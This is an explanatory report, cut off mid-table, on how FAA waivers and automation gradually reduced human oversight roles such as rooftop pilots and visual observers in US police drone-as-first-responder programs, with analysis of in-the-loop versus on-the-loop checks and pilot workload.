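# How human-in-the-loop requirements erode in public-safety drone and robotics programs

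## The human roles in a police drone or robot mission

A drone as first responder (DFR) program keeps small camera drones at fixed sites, usually rooftops, and sends them to emergency calls, in most cases to arrive before officers do. A pilot indoors steers the drone or supervises its flight, and the pilot and the officers on their way watch live video, the officers on their phones and car computers. The people who decide what the drone does are therefore not at the scene when it arrives. Police also carry drones in patrol cars and drive ground robots into places too dangerous for people, but in those missions an officer has usually reached the scene before the machine starts to move.

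The first program began in Chula Vista, a California city of about 280,000 people near the Mexican border. The first rooftop launches were on 22 October 2018, according to the police department's *Drone Program* page on the city's website. *Chula Vista Police Department's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (Hickman and Jenkins, 2024), a case study for the US Justice Department, traces the idea to a unit of plainclothes officers who drove unmarked cars to high-priority calls ahead of the uniformed response and reported what they saw. The drone took over this scouting but created new work, because somebody had to launch it, fly it, keep it away from other aircraft and interpret its video.

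### How many programs exist, and what a waiver is

Nobody has an exact count of drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023), a paper from the not-for-profit research organisation MITRE, put the number at 16 or more police departments, out of nearly 18,000 in the country. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies held the federal waiver that a program needs, though some had not yet launched one, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group. One vendor, Flock Safety, had DFR contracts with 85 police departments that month, according to *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* (Karp, 2026). Chula Vista's drones flew their 25,000th mission in May 2026.

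The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, ordinarily requires a drone pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. An officer at a desk cannot do that, so the department asks the FAA for a waiver, which is permission to depart from a specific rule under stated conditions, such as having a person on the roof watch for helicopters. A general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

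The FAA requires visual observers to watch the sky, and under its waiver system a police department cannot eliminate that role without the agency's consent. The department largely decides who listens to calls, flies the drone and reviews the video, and it can change those roles by rewriting a policy or a shift roster.

### One call, from the first words to the drone's return

In 2019 Chula Vista police received a report of a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. On a call like this, a call taker enters the details into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, the software that logs emergencies and tracks who is responding, and a dispatcher assigns officers. Someone must separately decide whether to launch a drone. At Chula Vista that is mainly the teleoperator, the police officer who flies the drone from headquarters. Hickman and Jenkins, whose team visited in September 2021, found that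 an officer already assigned to the call could ask for the drone, or the drone team could send it unasked. Dispatchers could in theory suggest a launch but typically did not.

Since April 2020 the teleoperator has also been able to hear callers live, through software called Live911, and can launch before the dispatcher has assigned anyone. This saves time, but the decision to launch may rest on a few seconds of a frightened caller's voice, before anyone else has assessed the call. Police in Brookhaven, Georgia, divide the work differently. *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from CJTTEC, a technology evaluation center linked to the Justice Department, describes a communications operator there who listens to the call, runs through a mental checklist (the type of call, the drone's line of sight, the safety of the officers) and then asks a pilot on the roof to launch. Weather and competing calls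 can also rule out a flight. Some agencies now let a sensor alert launch the drone without this deliberation.

Once the drone is in the air, the teleoperator steers it, points the camera and talks to the responding officers by radio. Miami Beach police split this work between a civilian employee, who flies the drone and studies the scene, and a sworn officer, who handles the radio. Watching for other aircraft is another job, which people outdoors did in the early programs.

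Someone then has to interpret the video. At the taco shop, the drone arrived in under a minute and a half. King and colleagues recount that the teleoperator described a man who was acting strangely and seemed to be talking to himself, and who later lit a cigarette with the supposed gun. The officers approached without drawing their weapons. In a Santa Monica case, the video at first appeared to confirm the report, since one of a group of teenagers pulled what looked like a handgun from a pocket. Later, while officers were still on their way, the camera showed a CO2 cartridge, which suggested a BB gun. A teleoperator who had stopped watching after the first sighting would have told the officers to expect a firearm.

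The video also affects whether officers come. Dispatchers assign them, but a teleoperator who finds nothing wrong can call them off. In one Chula Vista case, the drone found no sign of a reported fight at a gas station, so the teleoperator phoned the store clerk, who said the people had left. Chula Vista Police Department (2026) counts 4,629 occasions when the drone made a patrol response unnecessary, a little under one mission in five. If a teleoperator wrongly called officers off, the error would be hard to notice because no officer would arrive to discover it.

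The officers at the scene still make the decisions about force. Brookhaven, Chula Vista and Montgomery County, Maryland, all have written policies against arming the drones. But those officers hear the teleoperator's description before they see the person, and they prepare for a very different encounter if they hear "he has a gun" rather than "it's a lighter." Chula Vista staff believe that the drone has prevented shootings. They may well be right, but the evidence is the department's own accounts of particular calls, and Hickman and Jenkins note that the department does not formally evaluate the program.

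Finally, the drone flies home. After residents objected to being filmed on the return flight, Chula Vista told its operators to tilt the camera upward for that leg. Staff then check the aircraft, charge or swap the battery, and log the flight. Chula Vista logs its flights on a public map.

### Who did the work in the early programs

King and colleagues describe three jobs in the standard arrangement of 2023. The teleoperator, an experienced first responder, flew the drone from indoors. The remote pilot in command, who was legally responsible for the flight, stood within sight of the drone, typically on the launch roof, with a second controller in hand. Visual observers, one by day and two at night, helped watch for crewed aircraft. In their example of why the roof mattered, a teleoperator who sees only the drone's camera feed may never notice a low-flying helicopter, but the pilot on the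 roof can take control and move the drone out of the way.

The officer indoors usually flew the drone, but the FAA regarded the person on the roof as the pilot. Chula Vista's own officers served on the roof in 2018, and the department hired contractors for the role from 2019. The contractors also handled most launches and landings and the daily maintenance. Voice of San Diego (2021) found them under shade tents on roofs at four corners of the city, while an officer at the station watched a bank of screens.

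Departments wanted to eliminate the rooftop post almost from the start because of its cost. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Teleoperated Drones Help Police Tailor Responses*, an article from the program's early period, Captain Vern Sallee questioned whether the city could keep paying for years to have someone on a roof ten hours a day. He added that a second launch site would need a second rooftop pilot, although the same teleoperator could fly from either site. By 2023, rooftop pilots at four sites cost Chula Vista about $400,000 a year, while a drone with its cameras and software cost about $35,000. Police in Clovis, California, suspended their program partly because they could not keep a pilot on the roof, where summer temperatures could reach 110 degrees Fahrenheit.

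The pressure to remove the rooftop pilots came from their cost, and would have existed however well they did the job. *Drone as First Responder (DFR)* (Bruzee, 2022), a presentation by the sergeant who then supervised the program, listed automated flights and an end to the need for a pilot in command among the next steps. By mid-2026 the department had a drone that could launch, navigate and return by itself, according to *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (UAS Vision, 2026), a reprint of a San Diego Union-Tribune report.

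### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the image of a loop to describe a person's position in an automated process. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take a given action until a person decides it should. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

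People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a stricter distinction based on cause and effect. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning the process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent or change the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A practical test is whether the process waits or continues when the person does nothing. An influential scale of automation levels, published in 2000, places a computer that acts if the human approves just one step below a computer that acts unless the human objects within a set time. That one step changes the result of a human not responding, because the computer then acts instead of waiting.

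The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. The following applies this distinction to early Chula Vista missions, decision by decision.

| Decision | Who made it | If that person did nothing | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching | Teleoperator, sometimes at an officer's request | The drone stayed on the roof | In the loop |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Rooftop pilot, helped by observers | The flight continued | On the loop |
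| Calling off patrol officers | Teleoperator | Assigned officers still came | On the loop |
| Using force | Officers at the scene | No force | In the loop |
| Returning after a lost connection | Software | The drone flew back by itself | Teleoperator out of the loop |

The rooftop pilot in the second row was mostly correcting another person, which Baum and Laux's definition allows. The last row shows that even the first program left some actions to software. Staff had also programmed a geofence, a digital boundary that kept the drone between 200 and 500 feet and, for about two months, away from a construction crane. Baum and Laux count such limits as correction in advance, provided people can inspect the results and revise the limits. They consider a setting that nobody can revisit part of the design.

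### What can happen to a human role

When a department automates part of this chain, one option is to remove the human role and leave the work undone, perhaps because the drone flies so low that other aircraft are unlikely to be there. Another is to replace the person with a tested substitute. The FAA let police in Pearland, Texas, try this with cameras that cover the whole sky around the launch site, and in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, FAA manager Kerry Fleming speaks of "replacing a visual observer with technology". Whether this is a replacement or a removal depends on how well the technology detects aircraft, which has to be measured.

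The human role can also move to another point in the chain of decisions. Miami Beach police are testing a system that launches a drone when an officer requests backup at a traffic stop and locates the officer through the signal from a body-worn camera. A human still decides, but it is the officer on the street instead of the pilot. A department can also keep the person in place while the role loses its effect. The role then becomes a nominal check, a formal approval that cannot change the outcome.

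If a gunshot sensor launches a drone, no person decides on that flight, although someone decided earlier which alerts should trigger a launch. By Baum and Laux's standard, the human role has been moved rather than removed only if people keep reviewing those launches and can change the rule.

### How to recognise a nominal check

A person can be in the loop without being an effective check. Baum and Laux give the example of someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without real judgment. That person is in the loop because the process cannot run without the click, but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may offer more protection. They say such a person needs capacity, information and authority. Their example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct, shows that the person also needs time. A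 human check is therefore nominal unless the person has the time to act, the information to see that something is wrong, the skill to respond, and the authority to make that response take effect.

The rooftop pilot, on balance, seems to be a real check when the drone is close to the launch site. If a helicopter appears one nautical mile away, cruising at 120 knots, it will arrive in about thirty seconds. That is short, but it gives the pilot, who can see both aircraft, enough time to make the drone descend or turn away. The pilot's license doesn't guarantee flying skill, because the FAA's basic drone certificate requires a written exam but no flight test. However, Chula Vista's contractors routinely handled launches and landings. The law treats the rooftop pilot as the pilot, and the second controller lets the pilot take control. It is less clear how readily a contractor would take a drone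 away from a police officer in the middle of an emergency, and a count of actual takeovers would help answer that.

From 2019, Chula Vista's waiver allowed its drone to fly up to three nautical miles from the pilot. The aircraft was about 81 centimeters across, so it filled roughly 1.5 arcminutes of the pilot's view at one nautical mile and 0.5 at three. Normal eyesight resolves about one arcminute, so at three nautical miles the drone is at best a speck. The pilot may still spot a much larger helicopter at that distance, but cannot judge by eye how close it is to the drone. The pilot's legal title, controller and training are unchanged, but the pilot now lacks the information needed for the check unless it comes from another source. According to King and colleagues, the FAA's waivers in 2023 still dealt with this by requiring visual observers along the drone's route.

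## How visual observers were replaced by sensors and altitude limits

In March 2019, Chula Vista received permission to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning out of the pilot's view. This enlarged the area its program could cover from three square miles to nearly 40, according to Police Magazine's *Cape Works with FAA for Approval* (2019), a release from the company that supplied the software. One person on a roof can't watch that much sky, so the department could either post observers along the drone's routes or persuade the FAA to accept an alternative. Over the next six years, the FAA accepted low altitude in emergencies, then sensors, and finally adopted a standard waiver that requires no observer.

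### The 2020 emergency waiver

On 25 June 2020, after months of discussion, the FAA granted the first exception, a waiver that let Chula Vista police fly drones out of sight with no observer in emergencies that would have endangered the observer or pilot. DroneLife (2020) lists active shooters, hostage situations, hazardous materials, bomb threats and fires among these emergencies. An observer who can clearly see a drone above an armed suspect may also be visible to the suspect, so under the usual rule departments had to either expose someone or keep the drone on the ground.

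The waiver's terms appear in Skydio's *Celebrating Chula Vista's Close Proximity, Low Altitude BVLOS Drone Waiver*, a post on the drone manufacturer's website by a former commander of the department's drone team. The drone had to stay within 1,500 feet of the pilot, no more than 50 feet above the nearest obstacle and no more than 400 feet to the side of it. The pilot had to bring it back into view as soon as practical. The FAA calls this a shielded operation, and the argument for it is that few crewed aircraft fly that close to buildings and trees. The department had proposed a stricter limit of 1,000 feet from the pilot, with first responders on the ground serving as "modified" observers, but the FAA required neither.

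Low altitude and a nearby pilot replaced the visual observer in Chula Vista in 2020. DroneDJ's *Chula Vista Police Department receives special FAA approval* (2020) reported that the department had to use the Skydio 2 because it detects and avoids objects. Skydio's own post contradicts this, and the company had every reason to mention such a requirement if there was one. The Skydio 2 steers around trees, walls and light poles, which protects the drone and the people beneath it but is little help against a helicopter approaching from a mile away.

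Groves reports in *Celebrating the FAA's Tactical BVLOS Announcement for Public Safety Agencies* that the FAA later invited every public safety agency to apply for similar terms. FAA staff were still explaining the application at a conference in 2025. By July of that year, the FAA had stopped accepting new applications and renewals because a much broader waiver had replaced this one.

### Radar, cameras and position broadcasts

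The emergency waiver was of little use to ordinary DFR programs, whose drones may fly a mile or more to reach a call. In 2023 the FAA began accepting electronic substitutes for the observer on those flights too. Police in Pearland, Texas, paired their sky-watching cameras with a receiver for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position by radio. Police1's *FAA announces drone waiver updates to enhance safety, expand operations*, a sponsored column, describes Pearland as the first test case for how well such equipment detects aircraft.

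Campbell, California, followed in October 2024 with a system that combined radar, cameras and ADS-B. The city's program had previously needed a second person away from the station to watch the sky, and it could fly only in daylight. Under the new waiver, a single pilot could fly day and night, according to the Campbell Police Department (2024). Police1's *Navigating the latest FAA drone regulation updates for public safety* (2025) called the waiver experimental and reported that the FAA would review its data over the coming months to decide how other agencies could follow. Charles Werner, who wrote the column, directs the drone association DRONERESPONDERS and had helped Campbell obtain the waiver.

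Other agencies soon followed. In November 2024, one month after the Campbell announcement, the FAA introduced a shielded waiver that let public safety agencies fly up to a mile from the pilot without observers. In December it let police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, run a DFR program without observers at up to 200 feet. That approval took five weeks, according to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*. In January 2025 police in Elk Grove, California, announced that they had permission to fly citywide at up to 400 feet, using detect-and-avoid technology instead of observers. Police Magazine's *California Agency Receives Permission for Citywide DFR Program* (2025) adds that Elk Grove had safely completed more than 1,000 flights since May 2024. Nearly all of those flights must have come before the approval, so they don't show whether flying without observers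 is safe.

The FAA does not appear to have published an evaluation of the Campbell trial. Even a favorable evaluation would support only some of the later waivers, because Campbell tested radar and cameras as well as an ADS-B receiver, and most later programs use only the receiver and a height limit. Jakee Stoltz, who handles aviation regulation at Skydio, traces those low-altitude waivers to a separate approval for New York police in about September 2024, which took more than a year to obtain (Stoltz (2025), in *FAA Part 91 BVLOS Waiver Deep Dive*).

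### The standard waiver of 2025

In April 2025 the FAA turned these case-by-case decisions into a standard process. An applicant now sends a form, a letter, a short description of the operation, and a checklist on which a responsible person initials each condition. The department does not have to list its launch sites or name a drone model. According to a later history on Police1, processing time fell from about 11 months to about a week. Stoltz reported that the simpler version of the waiver took an average of six days in spring 2025, with some approved in a single day.

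The simpler version limits the drone to 200 feet, or somewhat higher if it stays close to a structure. The other allows 400 feet but requires detect-and-avoid equipment that can find aircraft with no ADS-B transmitter. The FAA's FAQ, *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), reports that about 87% of applicants fit the 200-foot version and 13% have the equipment for the other.

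| | Emergency waiver, 2020 | 200-foot waiver, 2025 | 400-foot waiver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | Emergencies too dangerous for an observer or exposed pilot | Public safety missions in general | Public safety missions in general |
| Height | 50 feet above the nearest obstacle | 200 feet, or higher beside a structure | 400 feet within sensor coverage, 200 feet elsewhere |
| Distance from the pilot | 1,500 feet | No fixed limit | Depends on the sensors |
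| Main protection against collision | Low altitude and a nearby pilot | Low altitude and an ADS-B receiver | Radar, cameras or microphones, plus an ADS-B receiver |

The 200-foot version used the same reasoning as the emergency waiver but dropped most of its limits. Below 200 feet the drone does not have to be near any obstacle, so the FAA counts a flight over an open field as shielded. The FAA also loosened the limit on flying higher near structures. In June 2025 a drone could exceed 200 feet only within 50 feet of an obstruction, and by early July the FAA's guidance had increased that distance to 100 feet.

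Stoltz told his audience that the FAA had removed the older option of pairing an indoor pilot with an outdoor observer who scans the sky. The FAA's guidance still encourages observers, and a department may post one, but doing so no longer gets it permission to fly higher.

### The conditions in Chula Vista's waiver

Chula Vista, where contractors once sat on four roofs, now holds a 200-foot waiver. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) for the department runs from 9 June 2025 to 30 June 2029 and contains 37 provisions. These are the ones that take over the observer's work:

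- The department must use a receiver that picks up both ADS-B frequencies. It must control the receiver itself, carry it on the drone or use a data service that the FAA has approved.
- The pilot must be aware of nearby air traffic, keep a safe distance and give way to all crewed aircraft.
- The drone must carry a flashing light visible from one mile by day and three miles at night.
- Visibility at the control station must be at least three miles, and the drone must stay well clear of clouds.
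- If the drone loses its connection, it must return along a preset route within the same height limits.
- The department must report to the FAA every pass within 500 feet of a crewed aircraft and every loss of control.

Before a flight, the pilot should also work through a checklist of hazards within a mile of the route, including helipads and low-level helicopter routes. During "critical/urgent" operations, the FAA only asks the pilot to consider the checklist. The exemption makes sense when time is short, and a department can study its helipads in advance, but medical and police helicopters are also most likely to appear during urgent calls.

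The waiver lets the department largely decide how to use the receiver. It sets no minimum warning time and does not require an alarm. The department also certifies its own pilots, and the FAA does not require them to hold an FAA remote pilot certificate for these flights. Flying's *COA Loophole* argues that this arrangement raises serious questions about professionalism and public safety.

In February 2026 the FAA extended the permission around two airfields, Brown Field and a Navy landing field at Imperial Beach. Chula Vista's pilots may now fly up to 200 feet within mapped areas there without contacting air traffic control, even where the FAA's standard map sets a lower ceiling.

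### What each substitute misses

An ADS-B receiver detects only aircraft that transmit. US rules require transmitters around the busiest airports and at high altitudes, but a small airplane can legally cross much of the country without one. Police and military aircraft have also been able to switch theirs off on sensitive missions. But the receiver works at night and can pick up an airplane several miles away that no observer would see. Stoltz says public flight-tracking websites are a poor replacement for the receiver because they may have gaps at low altitude and show aircraft late.

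The indoor pilot also has to watch the traffic display while flying the drone, working the camera and talking to officers, whereas the rooftop observer had only one job. Stoltz warned departments that a pilot absorbed in the video may have no time to study a traffic map, and advised them to check whether their alerts leave enough time to react. If the alert comes when a helicopter is a mile away, the pilot has less than half a minute to notice it, work out where the helicopter is going and move the drone. If the drone's light is visible from only a mile away, the helicopter crew has no more time than that, even if they are looking in the right direction.

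The height limit protects against collisions with most airplanes, which normally stay at least 500 feet up. Helicopters may fly lower and must descend through the drone's airspace to land. In Elgin, Illinois, a map that drone operators commonly use showed no airspace restrictions, although there were hospital heliports in and near the city. The police knew about the heliports and programmed the drone to stay out of the area around each. Their waiver set no specific distance from a heliport, so avoiding them depended on local knowledge.

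The argument for low altitude depends heavily on local air traffic. In February 2024, the FAA accepted shielding as part of the case for inspecting infrastructure on a ranch owned by the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma. Chicago police now fly across their city under the 200-foot waiver with an ADS-B receiver and no radar, according to Skydio's *Chicago Police Department*. The height limit is similar, but Chicago presumably has many more helicopters overhead than the ranch does.

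Detect-and-avoid equipment addresses the biggest gap in ADS-B by finding aircraft that transmit nothing. Radar does this by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Cameras and microphones can also detect these aircraft. But buildings block radar, fog blinds cameras and city noise drowns out distant engines. The FAA requires the equipment to meet published technical standards and applicants to describe it in detail. Skydio's *Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Waiver* explains that the 400-foot permission applies only where the sensors can detect aircraft. Outside that area, the drone has to come down to 200 feet.

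### How many agencies fly without observers

Published counts of the early waivers differ by a factor of almost twenty. The EFF, citing an FAA representative, reports 976 DFR waivers between 2018 and April 2025, while Police1's history reports about 50 between 2018 and early 2024. The extra year explains little of the gap, since Werner estimated in early 2025 that only about 40 agencies were running a DFR program or working toward one.

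The two figures probably count different things. The FAA describes DFR as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", so it has no category of DFR waiver to count. Its 976 most likely includes emergency waivers and other BVLOS permissions for public safety agencies, perhaps with several for the same department. Chula Vista received at least four successive approvals between 2019 and 2021. The 50 is closer to the number of departments that could send drones from fixed sites to emergency calls. A breakdown of the 976 by type would show whether this explanation is correct.

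The FAA has probably approved well over 1,600 waivers since April 2025. Its online list has reached 1,600 entries since the EFF counted more than 1,000 agencies in February 2026, but the list seems to be incomplete. In an earlier copy, which ran roughly from newest to oldest, the 825th of 952 entries was number 136 in the 2026 series. The earlier 2026 waivers would fill most or all of the 127 entries after it, leaving almost no room for those from 2025. Chula Vista's waiver is number 294 in the 2025 series, which fits Stoltz's estimate of about 300 approvals in the first two months.

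### Whether the observer was replaced or dropped

There is a good case that removing visual observers reduced safety very little. An observer cannot judge distances several miles away and sees poorly at night. A receiver is better at detecting any aircraft that transmits its position, and radar can find many of the others. The FAA also kept some protection by requiring departments to buy sensors if they want to fly at 400 feet, where drones are more likely to meet other aircraft.

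But cost clearly drove the change too, since departments had long wanted to stop paying for observers on roofs. The FAA opened the shielded waiver a month after the Campbell trial began, before it could have learned much from the data, and most applicants then chose the version that needs no radar. That version has no substitute for an observer who can spot aircraft that don't transmit their position, so the FAA is relying on such aircraft rarely flying that low.

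On balance, the 400-foot waiver replaces the observer, though no published results from police flights show how well the replacement works. The 200-foot waiver mostly removes the observer and reduces the chance that one will be needed. That may be a reasonable trade over a suburb with no heliport, but it is harder to defend near a hospital, where the added risk falls on a helicopter crew and their patient. Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that FAA safety analyst John Meehan has criticized public safety agencies for waiver requests that "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders. The same objection applies here if agencies save on observers by increasing the risk to other aircraft.

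Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations* reports that Meehan told the 2025 conference there had been 15 collisions between drones and crewed aircraft, often because the pilot did not see the drone in time. The article gives no period for the figure and does not separate police drones from hobbyists' drones, so the figure does not settle whether police can fly safely without visual observers. Close passes would be more informative, because they are likely to be far more common than collisions and the waivers require departments to report them. But an ADS-B receiver cannot detect an aircraft that does not transmit, so some of the most worrying close passes may go unreported.

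Calculating a rate also requires the number of hours flown. Departments must record their flight time, but the FAA no longer requires regular reports and receives those records only if it asks for them.

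## From one pilot per drone to one pilot for several

When the FAA stopped requiring people outdoors, each police drone in the air still had its own pilot indoors. In September 2025 the agency relaxed that requirement too, letting the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department make one remote pilot in command responsible for up to four drones at once. The New York Power Authority, a public electric utility, received a similar approval in January 2026, and in March the FAA created a streamlined process for public safety agencies. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) lists 12 more agencies that received approval that month, including the police in New York City, San Francisco, and Sunny Isles Beach, a small city in Florida.

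The FAA went from the first approval to a routine procedure in six months. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reads this as a sign that the agency considers the arrangement proven. That may well be the FAA's view, but outsiders can't check it, because Skydio's announcement of 26 March did not include the waivers' conditions. The waivers may limit how many emergencies one pilot handles at a time, require special training, or do neither. Player and Stoltz work for Skydio, which makes the drones these approvals cover, and their post contains no measurements of pilots' workload in Las Vegas.

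### What the software takes over

An agency that wants such a waiver has to explain how one pilot can supervise several drones without making the flights less safe. Skydio answers that its software does most of the flying. The pilot chooses a destination, and a feature called Pathfinder works out a route around buildings and terrain and keeps the drone within its height limit. One screen shows live video from every drone and a map of the drones and any other aircraft broadcasting their positions. The pilot can take manual control of any drone with a click.

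A set of controls called Fleet Commands makes all the drones pause, descend or fly home together, for example when a helicopter comes in low. Each drone also responds to its own emergencies automatically. It flies back if its battery runs low or it loses its connection, and it opens a parachute if it goes out of control. If it cannot land in its dock, the box where it recharges between flights, it flies to a landing area the department chose in advance.

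Player and Stoltz describe the pilot's new job as less "hands-on flight control" and more "orchestration". The pilot is still in the loop when deciding where to send a drone, but is on the loop for the route, which the software flies unless the pilot steps in. The pilot is out of the loop when a parachute opens, since no one could react in time.

The automatic emergency responses are the strongest part of Skydio's case, because they work even when the pilot is looking at something else. DroneXL makes the stronger claim that one drone's emergency will not cause the pilot to lose track of the others. Only tests with pilots could support that, because a parachute opening over a busy street is likely to draw the pilot's attention away from the other drones.

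Fleet Commands depend on the pilot noticing the danger first. The multi-drone approvals keep the ordinary waiver's 200-foot limit and ADS-B receiver, so a helicopter that isn't broadcasting ADS-B still doesn't appear on the map, and the pilot may now have four separate areas to watch. If a helicopter threatens one drone and the pilot uses a Fleet Command to make all four descend, officers elsewhere may lose their view of an armed suspect. The pilot can instead move only the drone in danger, but has to identify it first.

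### The staffing argument

Player and Stoltz call staffing "the number one hurdle" for a growing drone program. They argue that a department has to hire in proportion to its fleet if it needs one pilot for every drone in the air, but not if one pilot can fly four. This is a vendor's view, and Skydio can sell more drones if the supply of pilots stops being the limit. The argument is still plausible, because cost also made departments want to remove the rooftop pilots.

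In DroneXL's version of the argument, a department that could not justify a dedicated pilot for every dock can now justify one pilot for four docks. This exaggerates the saving, because a pilot who works indoors can already fly from whichever dock is closest to the call, so a department needs only enough pilots for the drones in the air.

DroneXL reports that the Las Vegas department logged more than 10,000 flights in 2025, or about 27 a day, and had 13 rooftop launch sites by September. Assuming 20 minutes per flight, the fleet spends about nine hours a day in the air, so on average less than one drone is flying. Calls do not arrive evenly, and the program is growing. But the calculation suggests that the waiver saves labor mainly when several calls come in together, which is also when a pilot has the most to watch.

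In the police examples that Player and Stoltz give, the pilot has two drones in the air but only one scene to watch, and the software handles the drone in transit. In the first example, a drone over a long incident runs low on battery, and the pilot sends a second to relieve it while the first flies itself home. In the second, a new call comes in as an incident is ending, and the pilot sends another drone while the first returns. Player and Stoltz describe four drones working at once only for inspections and security patrols along preset routes. If departments used the waivers only in these ways, the demands on police pilots would grow fairly little. But the approval covers up to four drones, and a department under pressure will be tempted to use all of them.

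### What Part 108 would do to the pilot's role

Under the waivers, each drone still has one person as its legal pilot, even if that person is supervising four drones. Part 108, the FAA's planned general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, would change this for the operations it covers. The FAA's proposal for the rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), describes it as performance-based, meaning it sets the results an operator must achieve and leaves much of the method open. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), says the rule would replace a patchwork of waivers and exemptions, and that public safety is among its intended uses.

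The proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation that operates the drones. An operations supervisor would answer for the organisation's flights as a whole, and a flight coordinator would oversee flights in progress.

There is a good argument for making the organisation responsible, because that puts the duty on the people who control staffing. Under a multi-drone waiver, a police pilot is legally responsible if a flight goes wrong, but does not decide how many colleagues are on shift, which software the department buys or how many drones it assigns to one person.

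The risk is that no one is then assigned to watch a given drone. A coordinator who is on duty throughout a flight, has few enough drones to follow and can stop any of them is meaningfully on the loop. If the coordinator looks at a drone only after the software reports a fault, the human check covers only faults the software can detect. A coordinator with too many drones to follow would be only a nominal check, with the authority to intervene but without the information to know when.

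The proposal would also change which aircraft must give way. Chula Vista's waiver requires its pilots to give way to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108 as proposed, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to the drone, Ryan reports. This would shift a difficult task from a coordinator with many drones to airplane and helicopter pilots, who may not see a small drone until it is very close. The exceptions include aircraft using airports and heliports, the airspace around busier airports, and the most densely populated areas. Many police drones fly in such places, so a city department might gain little.

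The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026, which suggests it had doubts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. The law required the FAA to issue it by 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. The agency missed that deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), and the rule was still under review on 8 December. Until it takes effect, police departments depend on waivers, and some may keep using them afterwards. Chula Vista's waiver runs until June 2029.

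### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of people and robots estimate a manageable number with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can work before it needs a person. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then has to spend on it. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the pilot can give three other drones 30 seconds each before coming back to it. The fan-out is 90/30 + 1, or four drones.

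These figures are illustrative, chosen to match the number in the FAA's approvals, and police departments do not appear to have published real ones. Small changes in them can change the fan-out. When a drone needs help, the pilot may take a while to notice, finish with another drone and remember what this one was doing. If that adds 15 seconds, the interaction time becomes 45 seconds and the fan-out drops to 90/45 + 1, or three.

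The formula also works with averages, and a pilot with four drones at a fan-out of four has no time to spare. In the example, each drone needs attention for 30 seconds out of every 120, or a quarter of the time. If the four drones need attention independently of each other, the chances at any given moment are:

| Drones that need the pilot | Calculation | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75⁴ | 32% |
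| One | 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ | 42% |
| Two or more | The remainder | 26% |

So for about 16 minutes in every hour, at least two drones need the pilot at once and at least one has to wait. This happens about 16% of the time with three drones and 6% with two. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because a waiting drone still needs attention and is therefore more likely to overlap with the next one.

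The drones' needs are also not really independent. A thunderstorm or a network failure affects the whole fleet, and a single large incident may occupy several drones. Skydio's software helps with part of this problem. When the weather forces every drone to land, the pilot can land them all with one command, so the workload hardly depends on the size of the fleet. But a fleet-wide command doesn't help when two drones are over different emergencies and a person in each video reaches into a jacket.

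*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses fan-out to estimate that one pilot could supervise 10.6 drones in simulated building inspections. Xu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they expect delays, poor video and greater risk on real flights to lengthen the interaction time and shorten the periods when the drones can work alone.

### The Oregon State and Wing study

Delivery companies are aiming for many more drones per pilot. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots from the drone delivery company Wing on a simulator with up to 96 drones in the air. One stated aim of the study, a joint project of Oregon State University and Wing, is to inform regulators about how far such operations can safely grow.

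Seven of Wing's certified pilots took part. The researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings, which left six men aged 28 to 45. Each supervised a simulated delivery fleet over the Dallas–Fort Worth area in two one-hour sessions on the same day. The first session was supposed to have 25 to 30 drones in the air and the second 80 to 100. Three pilots had 10 launch sites in the first session and the other three had 24, while all six had 24 in the second.

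Every session had the same six ten-minute parts. Three were routine. In another, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, and in another, two did. The researchers designed these encounters so that the pilot should keep watch without stopping deliveries. In the final part, the weather report changed to high winds or low cloud, and the pilot was supposed to pause the whole operation.

The pilots wore eye trackers, chest straps, armbands and microphones. An algorithm used these signals to estimate their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as overload and below 20 as underload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered three questions in each part about what was happening and what they expected to happen next.

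| | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots analysed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
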